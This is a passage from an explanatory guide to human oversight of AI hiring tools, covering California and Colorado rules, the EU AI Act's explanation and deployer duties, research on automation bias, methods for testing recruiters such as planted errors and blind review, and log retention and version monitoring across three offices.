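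An opt-out may cost an employer less than an appeal process. If Sacramento receives 4,000 applications and 5 per cent of applicants opt out, recruiters must read 200 files without scores, which takes 20 hours at six minutes each. If it offers appeals instead and 2 per cent of 3,900 rejected applicants use them, the 78 appeals take about 58 hours at 45 minutes each. The opt-out also avoids asking a colleague to admit a mistake.

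Under an exception for hiring decisions, the employer need not offer either route if it uses the tool solely to assess a person's ability to perform and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. A score that also predicts how long an applicant will stay in the job does not solely assess ability, and a vendor may add such a factor in an update. To rely on the exception, the employer needs evidence that high scorers do the job better, along with its tests of selection rates. A vendor's contractual promise of accuracy does not count as that evidence.

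### Discipline and dismissal under SB 947

California's SB 947 concerns an employer's existing workers. It sets a start date of 1 July 2027, but employers should confirm that it became law, and in what form, before relying on it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill on the same subject, SB 7, in October 2025.

SB 947 bars an employer from disciplining or dismissing a worker based solely on an automated system. If the employer primarily relies on such a system, a person must corroborate the output, and the employer may not use output that nobody can corroborate. The worker must also receive notice.

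Suppose software in the Sacramento call centre reports that an employee avoided 14 calls in a month and recommends a written warning. Her supervisor checks the 14 times against the telephone company's records and finds that the line was down for nine of them. The other five may justify a conversation but probably not a warning. If he had checked only the software's own dashboard, he would have corroborated nothing, because it repeats the same information.

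Other outputs can't be checked this way. If the software rates the employee's attitude at 3 out of 10 from her tone of voice, the supervisor has no separate record of her attitude to compare it with. He could listen to the calls and form his own view, but he would then be relying on the calls, so his reasons should refer to what she said in them.

The measure does not define "primarily relies", which will cause arguments. The employer could say that the supervisor made the decision and the software only brought the matter to his attention. The worker could reply that there would have been no case without the software. One possible reading comes from New York City's hiring rules, where the test is whether a tool's output carries more weight than any other criterion, but those rules are not binding in California. An employer can avoid the argument by corroborating the output whenever software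 prompts a disciplinary case. For 60 such cases a year, at half an hour each, the checks would take 30 hours.

### The right to an explanation in the EU

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people the right to a clear and meaningful explanation from a deployer that bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk AI system. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure, and only when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

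Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right does not depend on a decision being solely automated, so a job applicant could use it even if a recruiter had read her file carefully. It gives her an explanation but no review, and the article sets no deadline for the reply. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so some requests will fall under the GDPR's right of access instead.

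The start date of Article 86 is open to argument. The regulation that delayed the high-risk duties postponed the chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in a later chapter. But an applicant can invoke Article 86 only against a high-risk system, and the rules that classify those systems do not apply to hiring tools until December 2027. The better reading is that the right has no practical effect in recruitment before then.

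The employer can use most of its Colorado explanation in Dublin, because the explanations required in both places cover what the tool did and why the application failed. Colorado requires the employer to send an explanation to everyone the tool helped to reject, while Article 86 requires one only for those who ask. An employer that waits for a request before writing down its reasons will have to reconstruct them from memory.

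### What a review record should contain

Barnes & Thornburg advise employers to document how decision-makers evaluate what a tool produces. The record of a review has to let a stranger check the reviewer's work years later. The table continues the example of the payroll applicant, and its right-hand column shows what the record would contain if Ms Pruitt had only typed "reviewed and confirmed" into the database.

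| Field | Full entry | "Reviewed and confirmed" |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Received 20 February 2027, confirmed 24 February. The applicant says the tool miscounted her experience. | The date, if the email still exists |
| Reviewer | Joan Pruitt, under the mandate of 4 January. Neil Haddad made the original decision. | A login name |
| Tool and version | Version 4.2, score 41. Main factor: three years of payroll experience against five required. | The score |
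| Evidence read | CV, cover letter, the applicant's emails of 20 February and 4 March, and the job requirements posted on 5 January. No AI used. | Nothing |
| Reasons | The tool counted only her latest job. She has seven years in payroll, so our notice was wrong. The post also requires experience of managing staff. Her CV shows none, and she told me on 4 March that she has not managed anyone. | Nothing |
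| Outcome | Rejection stands. Reply sent 11 March, with the corrected reason. | "Confirmed" |
| Time spent | 45 minutes on 10 March | The moment of the click |

Both records uphold the rejection, so a high number of reversals does not distinguish a real review from an empty one. Ms Pruitt's entry is convincing because she disagreed with the tool about the applicant's experience and found a separate reason in the file for rejecting the applicant. Anyone can check that reason against the CV, the advertised requirements and the email of 4 March. If the advertisement had never mentioned managing staff, the same check would show that her reason was invented.

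The review behind the short entry may have been equally careful, and Ms Pruitt could have spent the same 45 minutes on it, but the employer could prove only that she clicked a button. The statute requires that she consider primary evidence and not default to the output, and the employer could prove neither.

Forms with a drop-down list of reasons have a similar weakness. If 60 of the year's 94 records give the reason as "insufficient relevant experience", they don't show how the reviewer assessed each of those 60 people. A better form has a free-text box and requires a few facts, such as the document on which the reviewer based the decision and the point on which the reviewer agreed or disagreed with the tool. Writing an entry like the one above takes about ten minutes, or about 16 hours a year for 94 reviews.

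The employer should record reversals in the same detail, including what the applicant received. If the post is still open, Ms Pruitt can invite her to an interview. If somebody else has started work, the employer might offer her an interview for the next similar vacancy. The record should include that offer and name the person who will arrange the interview, so that the applicant doesn't win her review and then hear nothing more.

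The payroll applicant's complaint also revealed a fault in the tool, which missed earlier jobs on her CV. If the same fault affected 3 per cent of the 4,680 people who received notices, that is about 140 people. At a request rate of 2 per cent, only about three of them would ask for a review. Ms Pruitt can correct those cases individually, but the employer has to search its own records to find the rest.

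## Whether human reviewers catch errors, and how to test them

Ms Pruitt found the tool's miscount because an applicant complained. The laws also expect reviewers with enough time, training and authority to find such mistakes unprompted. Researchers have tested that expectation in hiring, medicine and child protection. In some studies people accepted most of a machine's wrong advice, while in another they more often made the mistake of rejecting good advice. These studies don't show how an employer's own four recruiters perform, but the employer can test them.

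### Experiments on hiring decisions

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest experiments. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to each make twelve choices between two applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers or played a lending game for money, and the professionals' pay depended on how well one of the people they chose had done. Some professionals chose unaided, while others had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men.

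The researchers warned people using the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, but those people followed it as readily as the others followed the fair model. Unaided professionals had favoured women. The fair model removed that preference, while the generic model turned it into discrimination against women.

The professionals often ignored the model's advice. Even when the grades clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. The result is a problem for anyone who treats disagreement as a sign of good oversight, because these professionals still passed on the model's bias.

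The experiment was simpler than real hiring because the job was adding up numbers and recruiters saw six characteristics of each candidate, which tell them less than a CV does. Follow-up interviews with 13 participants better reflect office work. Participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, wanted better guidance on when to override, and were not told whether their decisions had turned out well. The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

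In an American experiment reported in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened the CVs of equally qualified candidates for 16 occupations with simulated AI models, some of which preferred applicants of a particular race. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. With a biased model, they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90 per cent of the time, a figure that *BiasLab* (2026) also cites. TechRepublic's headline, *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, wrongly describes the participants as recruiters and presents the maximum as the usual rate.

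Because the candidates in that experiment were equally qualified, no single choice was a mistake that a careful reviewer could have spotted. The bias appeared only when the researchers added up the choices, so a recruiter who reads one file at a time can't see it, no matter how long she takes.

### Clinicians and caseworkers

Medicine has clearer right answers. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. These figures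 do not predict what happens in a clinic, because the system was simulated and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong in 30 per cent of cases.

The effect was much smaller in the pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). Medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments with AI, they changed their minds about whether a sample was above a 25 per cent threshold only 67 times, correcting an error in 29 cases and abandoning a correct answer in 38. The paper puts automation bias at about 7 per cent (38 of 560), but the rate for wrong advice must be higher, because the 560 include assessments where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone.

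People also reject good advice, so a reviewer can make an accurate tool's results worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares samples from the US Military Academy at West Point and the general public. The rate of following wrong advice was 9.0 per cent at West Point and 3.9 per cent among the public, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. In a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, those who could use a large language model scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, and those who could not scored 74 per cent. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group.

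Some of this variation probably comes from who took part. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. All four that found none used experts on tasks that fitted their work. A few other studies of such experts did find bias, but their evidence for it was much weaker.

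Field studies have similar findings. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers at a child-welfare hotline saw some wrong risk scores because of a technical fault. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. The workers could compare the score with other information about the family. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a clinical trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' referrals. The researchers could not tell the notes of doctors who had its help from those of doctors who did not. This is evidence that the doctors didn't copy the chatbot's text wholesale, but it doesn't show whether they caught its errors.

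### Green's case against relying on reviewers

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies and argues that oversight rules can do harm even when everyone follows them. Green argues that most research shows people cannot reliably do what these policies ask. The policies then make flawed tools acceptable, because an agency that might have refused to buy one can point to the person who checks its results. When something goes wrong, the vendor and the agency can blame that person.

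In the employer example, the vendor could say it rejected nobody, because its contract describes the scores as advisory. The head of recruitment could say they approved the tool on the understanding that recruiters would decide. The recruiter had one minute for each file and agreed with the score. All three can describe their part honestly, but the recruiter's name is on the rejection.

SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), a blog post, cites Ben Wagner's term "quasi-automation" for using people as a rubber stamp, and Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for an employee who takes the blame for a machine's failure. Its example is Amazon. The company's lawyer wrote in 2018 that a system generated warnings and dismissals without supervisors' input, while the company said that supervisors could override it. The post also reports that Governor Newsom signed SB 947, California's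 bill on automated discipline and dismissal, on 30 September 2026.

A civil court need not treat the reviewer's signature as conclusive. Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026) reproduces the abstract of an article on Spanish and French law, which argues that courts should ask who controlled the conditions that mattered. But the reviewer's lack of control does not automatically make the deployer liable, and a claimant must still show that the poor oversight caused the harm.

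Green would keep human oversight and allow algorithms in government, but he wants agencies to justify a tool in writing before they adopt it, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then to submit that justification for public review and approval. In a policy brief on the draft EU AI Act, Walter (2023) similarly advised using human overseers only where they had proved effective for the case at hand.

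Green's general claim about people's abilities looks too strong given the hotline study and the experts who did better on their own work. His argument about blame still holds, because even a reviewer who catches most errors will approve some bad decisions made by a tool that someone else chose. A private employer has no public review to go through, but it can still collect evidence on its reviewers before deciding whether to launch.

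### Which conditions help

The usual reply to Green is that reviewers fail because organisations give them bad conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, so changing these might reduce it. In an experiment reported in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that designs that made people think before accepting advice, for instance by deciding first, reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but participants liked the most effective designs least.

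Other common remedies for automation bias have weaker support. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce this bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to check.

| Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Experience in the work | Reduced radiologists' errors but did not remove them |
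| A stake in the result | Weaker bias among experts doing their own work, though the studies differed in other ways too |
| Facts that are quick to check | People defer more as checking gets harder |
| Deciding before seeing the advice | Reduced over-reliance in an online experiment |
| More time | Time pressure did not make pathologists give in more often, but it made their errors larger |
| Explanations of the output | Mixed, and sometimes harmful |
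| A warning that the tool discriminates | People still followed the biased model as readily as others followed the fair one |
| Practice on files the tool got wrong, and no penalty for overriding | Experts recommend both, but none of these experiments isolates their effect |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends both measures in the last row. Both are sensible, but an employer that adopts them should not assume they work. The EU AI Act's call for overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias has the least support when the employer only presents a slide about it.

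The easiest improvement for the four recruiters is probably to show them the facts the tool relied on. If the screen shows "three years of payroll experience" next to the dates of each job on the CV, rather than only a score of 41, a recruiter can find a miscount in seconds without having to work out what the tool might have missed.

### Checklists and tests

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways of checking oversight. An auditor can use a checklist, asking whether the overseer has had training and whether a stop button exists. Or researchers can observe overseers and measure whether they detect wrong outputs and override them correctly. A checklist takes few resources but may approve oversight that catches no errors. Testing overseers gives direct evidence, but it requires people who know how to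 design experiments, and nobody has settled how often to repeat it.

They also point out that without concrete standards an organisation can justify almost any arrangement in hindsight. Four simple measures taken in advance make that harder.

### The rate of departure from the score

The employer can count how often a recruiter departs from the tool by advancing someone it scored below the cut-off or rejecting someone it scored above. Suppose one recruiter handles 3,000 applications in a year and never departs from the tool. If her true rate were 0.1 per cent, the chance of seeing no departures would be 0.999 to the power 3,000, or about 5 per cent, so her true rate is probably below 0.1 per cent. For any large number of cases with no event, dividing 3 by the number of cases approximates this upper limit.

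That result fits a very accurate tool, and it also fits a recruiter who never opens a file. More data of the same sort will not separate the two. The employer needs to know how often the tool is wrong, as these two invented tools show:

| In 3,000 applications | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scores | 30 | 600 |
| Wrong scores the recruiter overturns | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong scores she misses | 0 | 570 |
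| Rate of departure | 1% | 1% |

The recruiter catches every error with tool A but misses 95 per cent of them with tool B. A low rate of departure from a tool's advice therefore doesn't show, on its own, whether she catches errors. A high rate doesn't either, since the professionals in the Commission's experiment constantly departed from the advice and mostly lost money by doing so.

An employer that wants departures on file for Colorado might set a target of 5 per cent, or 150 in 3,000 applications. With tool A, only 30 scores are wrong, so at least 120 of those departures would replace a correct result with a wrong one. The recruiter would probably pick borderline files, where nobody would question her. The rate would then stay near 5 per cent whether the tool improved or broke, so it would no longer be a useful measure. A maximum does similar damage because it makes her hesitate to correct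 the errors she finds.

It is more useful to break the count down by recruiter, type of post and direction, and to read a sample of the files. If departures in one office fall from 3 per cent to zero in a month, someone should ask why.

### Time per case

Recorded times can show that a review did not happen. A 600-word CV takes about two and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute, so a recruiter who rejects 40 people in ten minutes has not read their CVs. The employer should check the fastest rejections first. The pathology experiment gives reason to doubt that more time would fix automation bias.

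### Agreement between two blind reviewers

To find the tool's errors, the employer needs something to compare the scores with. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that many tasks have no agreed true outcome, and nobody can prove who deserved an interview. As a workable substitute, the employer can have two recruiters read the same file without seeing the score or each other's decision. If both would advance an applicant whom the tool scored at 38, the score is probably wrong by the employer's own standards.

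Those standards may be loose. Suppose two recruiters read the same 100 files blind. Both advance 14, both reject 70, and each advances eight that the other rejects. They agree on 84 per cent of the files, but because each rejects 78 per cent, they would agree on about 66 per cent by chance (0.78 × 0.78 + 0.22 × 0.22). Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they achieve, which here is (0.84 − 0.66) ÷ (1 − 0.66), or about 0.53. With agreement that moderate, the employer should clarify the job's requirements before it blames the tool for differing from either recruiter.

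Blind reading also measures the score's influence. The employer takes 200 archived files and shows recruiters the score on 100 of them, chosen at random. If the recruiters agree with the tool on 80 of the files without scores and 97 of those with scores, the score changed about 17 decisions in every 100, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 8 to 26. Some of those changes may be improvements. In Denver, this result would make it very hard to argue that the score has no material influence.

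### Planted errors

The most direct test is to give recruiters scores known to be wrong and count how many they catch. Somebody outside recruitment writes 100 applications that clearly meet the requirements, gives each a low score and mixes them into the ordinary queue over six months. The recruiters will read about 6,000 real applications in that time, so the planted errors are under 2 per cent of the total. A much higher share would make recruiters more careful than usual, as would announcing the date, so they should know that tests take place but not when.

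The applications must be fictional, because a false score could lead the employer to wrongly reject a real applicant. Someone also has to withdraw the fictional applicants before the interview stage and exclude them from the hiring statistics.

Suppose the recruiters catch 62 of the 100. By the usual formula (Wilson's method), the 95 per cent interval for the share of such errors they catch runs from about 52 to 71 per cent. If they caught 12 of 20 in a smaller test, the interval would be much wider, from 39 to 78 per cent. For the same reason, the employer shouldn't rank its four recruiters on 25 errors each, or conclude that a change to the screen helped because the next test gives 74 of 100. The interval for that 12-point improvement runs from about −1 to 25 points, so the change may not have helped.

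The most useful finding may be which kinds of error the recruiters miss, and the overall rate does not show this. The 62 errors they caught might consist of 45 out of 50 miscounted years of experience and 17 out of 50 undervalued foreign diplomas. The employer would then know that the recruiters can check dates but do not recognise many of the diplomas, and it could give them a reference list or send those files to somebody who does.

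A recruiter who advanced everybody would catch all 100 errors, so the employer also has to check her ordinary decisions. It can have two colleagues do a blind review of a sample of the low scorers she advanced. If they would have rejected most of those people, she is overriding the score too often.

Planted errors will not reveal the kind of bias Wilson and colleagues studied, where each choice is defensible. To detect it, the employer can submit the same fictional application under two names that suggest different ethnic groups, let the tool score both, and send them to different recruiters. Over a few hundred pairs, a difference between the groups in the share of applications advanced would show that the name matters, whether through the tool, the recruiters or both.

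### From test results to a launch decision

The measures are most useful together. Suppose two recruiters read 200 low-scoring files blind, which takes 40 hours in all, and agree that the tool was wrong about four of them. That is an error rate of 2 per cent, with an interval of about 0.8 to 5 per cent. If the tool scores 9,600 applicants below the cut-off in a year, it makes roughly 190 such errors. Recruiters who catch 62 per cent of these errors will miss about 73. Given the uncertainty in the error rate alone, they could miss anywhere from 30 to 180. These estimates also depend on real errors being no harder to spot than planted ones.

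Ms Dietz can compare that number with how many her recruiters would miss without the tool, which she can estimate from their blind disagreements. No law sets a pass mark. If she accepts 73 wrongly rejected applicants a year, her reasons should be in the file. If she doesn't, she can narrow the tool's use or have a second person read rejections from the weak category.

Laux and Ruschemeier think that, for now, only expert testimony can prove that automation bias affected a decision or that an oversight scheme is prone to it. An expert who has the employer's planted errors, the recruiters' answers and the dates can base an opinion on the recruiters' actual work. Langer and colleagues leave open whether to retest after system updates or changes of staff. This employer would have good reason to retest after either, since a result from version 4.2 and four recruiters is weak evidence about version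 5 or two new recruiters.

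## Monitoring, logs and version records while the system is in use

The employer tested version 4.2 of the tool with one period's applicants and four recruiters, and all three will change. For a tool that scores people, oversight during use mostly means counting a few things every month, keeping enough records to explain any single score later, and having someone who can act when the counts change. The useful things to track are how many applications the tool scored or failed to read, what share passed the cut-off, how often recruiters departed from the score, and which version was running.

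The EU AI Act requires deployers to monitor. Colorado's Act requires the developer to supply monitoring instructions but doesn't require the deployer to follow them. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), since replaced by the adopted text, called for those instructions to cover both aggregate data and the analysis of a single output that influenced a decision. A Denver employer that ignored its aggregate data might not breach the Act, but it could remain unaware of a discriminatory fault until someone brought a claim. California's civil rights rules on automated employment tools give employers another reason to monitor, because they make the quality, scope and recency of anti-bias testing relevant to a discrimination claim.

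### The EU deployer's continuing duties

Article 26 of the EU AI Act will apply to the Dublin office from December 2027 at the earliest. It requires deployers to take technical and organisational measures to ensure they use the system according to its instructions, so an email reminding staff to read the manual is unlikely to be enough. If the vendor validated the tool only on CVs in English, the office could set its database to send CVs in other languages to a recruiter without a score.

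The deployer must also ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, as far as it controls that data. The Dublin office does not control the vendor's training data, but it chooses the job requirements it enters and the file formats it accepts. Suppose 4 per cent of its 4,000 yearly applications arrive as photographs of a CV, which the tool reads as blank pages. Those 160 applicants would score near zero, and a monthly list of every score below 5 would reveal them.

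While the system runs, the deployer must monitor it on the basis of the instructions and, where relevant, pass information to the provider. What it does about a problem depends on whether harm may happen or already has:

- **Risk:** If the deployer has reason to think that the system, used as instructed, may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay.
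- **Serious incident:** The deployer must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

For a hiring tool, the most likely serious incident is a breach of discrimination law, for instance if a new version rejects nearly everyone over 55. The provider normally has no more than 15 days to report the incident to the authority, and that period can start on the day the deployer becomes aware of it. If the Dublin office takes a week to decide whom to call, it may use up about half of the provider's time.

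The payroll miscount that Ms Pruitt found is harder to classify. An occasional mistake about someone's work history is a fault to report to the vendor. If the tool mostly missed the earlier jobs of women who had taken career breaks, the same fault could amount to sex discrimination. The office therefore has to find out whom a fault affected before deciding which duty applies.

Article 26 also requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for a period appropriate to its purpose, and for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If the vendor hosts the tool and holds the logs, the Dublin office may have nothing to keep. The vendor has its own six-month minimum, after which it may delete them. The Act prescribes the minimum contents of a log only for remote biometric identification, so a hiring tool's log could lawfully omit the version number.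 The employer should ask for one line per application with the applicant's reference, the time, the version, the cut-off, the score, its main factors, and the recruiter's name and decision. (An AI agent that also sent the rejections would need a log of each action as well.)

### How long the laws require records to last

| Rule | What it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado ADMT Act, deployer | Records reasonably necessary to show compliance, which may include version identifiers, changelogs and material mitigation changes | Three years from the decision |
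| Colorado ADMT Act, developer | Version identifiers, changelogs, and documents and notices about material updates | Three years from the creation of the record |
| Colorado anti-discrimination law | Application forms, other hiring records and training records | Five years from the record or the hiring decision, whichever is later |
| California civil rights rules | Applications, selection criteria and the data an automated tool used or produced | Four years from the record or the hiring decision, whichever is later |
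| California privacy regulations | People's requests under the privacy statute and the business's responses | 24 months |
| EU AI Act, deployer | Automatic logs under the deployer's control | An appropriate period, at least six months |
| GDPR | All personal data | No longer than necessary |

Colorado's ADMT Act sets a minimum retention period of three years, but any longer period in other state or federal law applies instead. Colorado added a five-year period for hiring records to its anti-discrimination law in 2023. If Ms Pruitt reviews a rejection in December 2027, the employer therefore needs to keep proof of her training until December 2032, two years longer than the ADMT Act alone would require.

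The two periods in the ADMT Act also start at different times. A vendor that wrote the changelog for version 4.2 on 2 November 2026 may delete it three years later, on 2 November 2029. An employer that rejected someone with version 4.2 on 30 April 2027 may need that changelog until April 2032, so it should download each changelog when the new version arrives.

An organisation that scores the same person repeatedly has more records to keep. The National Law Review reports that Colorado's adopted rules expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection. A lender doing this work might score a borrower every month. Each decision that the score influences has its own three-year retention period, so the lender needs to know which system version and data were used for each one.

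California's civil rights rules also cover tools that only help a person decide, so they apply to the Sacramento office even if its recruiters' involvement exempts the tool from the privacy regulations. If the privacy regulations do apply, an applicant who asks in November how the tool scored her in April needs an explanation of the version used in April.

### One schedule for three offices

The employer can start each period from the last entry in the applicant's file, which satisfies the rules that count from whichever date is later.

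| Record | Denver | Sacramento | Dublin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application, log line and recruiter's reasons | 5 years | 4 years | 14 months |
| Notices, requests and review records | 5 years | 4 years | 14 months |
| Ethnicity data for bias tests, stored separately | 5 years | 4 years | Until the office has completed the test and any correction |
| Changelogs, vendor's instructions and monthly totals | 5 years after the last decision made with that version | Same | Same |

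The Dublin office's 14-month retention period is based on Irish equality law. A rejected applicant normally has six months to bring a discrimination complaint to the Workplace Relations Commission, which can extend the period to 12 months for reasonable cause. If the office rejects someone on 15 January 2028 and deletes the log six months later, she could complain on the last permitted day and the office would learn of it only after the log was gone. Keeping logs for 14 months covers the extended period and leaves two months for the office to learn of a complaint. If there is a complaint, the employer must keep that applicant's records until the case ends. California's civil rights rules expressly require the same.

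The GDPR makes a much longer period hard to defend. Some civil claims in Ireland can be brought up to six years later, but that would be a weak reason to keep the full files of 3,900 rejected applicants a year. The employer cannot use one retention period for all three offices, because five years would be far too long for Dublin's data, and deleting after 14 months would destroy records that Denver and Sacramento must keep. The database therefore needs an office field that controls the deletion date. In California, a business must also tell people how long it will keep their information, and may not keep it longer than reasonably necessary for the purpose it disclosed.

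Colorado residents who apply to Dublin are the difficult cases, because Colorado's Act requires the employer to keep records of decisions about them for three years, but the GDPR accepts a legal obligation as a reason for processing only if it comes from EU or national law. The employer would have to rely on its legitimate interests instead. If these applicants make up a tenth of those rejected in Dublin, as in the earlier estimate, there are 390 a year. After 14 months, the employer could strengthen its argument for keeping their records by deleting everything except the score, the version, the notice and any review.

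The Colorado Department of Law's August draft required a record of each human review to show, among other things, the reviewer's training, the times of the review, a written justification, and the reviewer's access to the required information about the tool. To prove that access, the employer needs the vendor's instructions as they stood on the day of the review, because a link to the current edition won't show earlier versions.

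### What counts as a material update

The Colorado General Assembly defined a material update as any update, patch, release, revision or new version that the developer knows or should know is likely to materially affect either the tool's outputs or performance, in a manner relevant to its intended use, or the intended use the developer has stated. The definition covers changes to model parameters, default settings and documentation. A vendor that lowers the default cut-off from 60 to 55 may therefore have made a material update without changing the model. Routine maintenance, cosmetic changes and bug fixes are excluded only if they have no such effect.

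The vendor's duty to notify deployers of material updates also covers deliberate changes that alter the tool's use, and changes to its intended use, limitations or risk mitigation. But the duty depends on what the vendor should expect. An update could leave the average score unchanged across hundreds of customers and still lower the scores of foreign-trained accountants, who might make up many of one employer's applicants. The contract should therefore require notice of every version change, even those the vendor considers unimportant. The EU AI Act does not generally require providers to announce updates, but they must inform deployers when they correct a system that does not comply.

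The employer makes changes too, and nobody will notify it of those. If Ms Dietz moves the cut-off or a manager rewrites the requirements for a post, that can affect applicants more than a new model would. These changes belong in the same register as the vendor's versions, with the date and the name of whoever approved them.

An update can also require a deployer to redo an assessment. The GDPR requires the employer to review its DPIA at least when the risk of the processing changes. In California, a deployer has 45 days after a material change to update its risk assessment. A change is material if it creates or worsens negative effects or weakens a safeguard. A deployer with a fundamental rights impact assessment has to check the update against the assessment's six elements.

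In Dublin, an update that significantly changes the tool's design would also end its exemption as an older product, so a new version in 2028 could start the office's duties under Article 26. The person who accepts updates has to ask the vendor each time whether the design has changed significantly.

### A rise from 20 to 26 per cent

Suppose the vendor corrects the fault that Ms Pruitt found and releases version 4.3 on 1 May 2027. The vendor describes the change as a bug fix in its release notes and does not notify the employer. The tool scores 1,000 applicants a month across the three offices. In April, 200 applicants scored above the cut-off, and in May 260 did.

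To see whether chance could explain the rise, the employer pools the two months, which gives an overall share of 23 per cent. The standard error of the difference between the months is √(0.23 × 0.77 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)), or about 1.9 percentage points, so the 6-point rise is about 3.2 standard errors. If nothing had changed, a difference at least that large in either direction would occur about once in 700 comparisons.

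An overseer who saw only Denver's figures would probably have missed the rise. With 333 applicants a month, the same rise is only 1.8 standard errors, which the overseer could reasonably put down to chance. Someone has to watch the totals for all three offices, and in this example that is Ms Dietz.

The calculation doesn't show that the update caused the rise, because a recruitment campaign could have brought in stronger applicants in May. The employer can separate the two explanations by scoring April's applications again with version 4.3, since the applicants are then the same. Its register might read:

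| Date | Entry | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June 2027 | Share above 60 was 20% in April and 26% in May, a difference of 3.2 standard errors. The log shows version 4.3 from 1 May. We had no notice. Vendor told. Tool stays on during checks, because more people are reaching the next stage. Ms Pruitt's mandate ended with version 4.2, so I signed a new one today. | Carol Dietz |
| 11 June | April's 1,000 files scored again with 4.3: 255 above 60. 70 people moved up and 15 moved down. Two recruiters read those 85 files without scores. They would advance 35 of the 70 and 3 of the 15. Impact ratio 0.90, against 0.89 before launch. | Neil Haddad |
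| 14 June | Keep version 4.3 and the cut-off of 60. Score the rejections from January to March again too, and contact suitable applicants whose posts are still open. Repeat the planted-error test by 31 July. DPIA and Sacramento risk assessment reviewed, reasons attached. | Carol Dietz |

The second entry shows that the update explains most of the rise and that half the people who moved up were unsuitable, which Ms Dietz could not have learned from the rise alone. She can accept that because a recruiter still reads their files. A suitable applicant who falls below the cut-off may get one minute of attention, so if the share had fallen to 14 per cent, she would have had good reason to stop the tool on 2 June and investigate afterwards. According to Taft's *Reminder* (2026), a law firm's note, California's opt-out probably means that businesses need a workable process without the tool. The employer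 could use the same process for everyone during a stoppage.

The vendor was wrong to treat the fix as too minor to announce. A bug fix that moves 85 applicants in 1,000 across the cut-off materially affects the output, and the vendor should have expected that from a change in how the tool counts experience. If the change was material under California's rules, the 45 days ran from 1 May to 15 June, and because the vendor said nothing, 32 of them had passed before the employer noticed.

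Ms Pruitt's mandate caused a further problem because it ended whenever the version changed. For a month she had no written authority to stop the tool or reverse a rejection, and nobody knew. A better clause would keep her powers in force until Ms Dietz signs a new mandate.

The last decision depends on the version record. Version 4.2 scored about 4,000 people between January and April. If April was typical, 280 of them would have passed with version 4.3, and recruiters would have advanced about 140 of those. The employer can find these people only if it has recorded which version scored each application.

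### Where the records usually fail

An employer that can see logs in a vendor's dashboard may not have its own copy. It loses access when the licence ends, but may need the records for another five years. Exporting the logs every month avoids this, and the employer can test the export by picking ten rejected applicants and trying to retrieve their log lines without the vendor's help. Barnes & Thornburg point out that individual recruiters and hiring managers may also use public AI platforms without going through the IT department. If a manager ranks candidates in a private chatbot account, the employer has no log, and so no record of the score or the version used.

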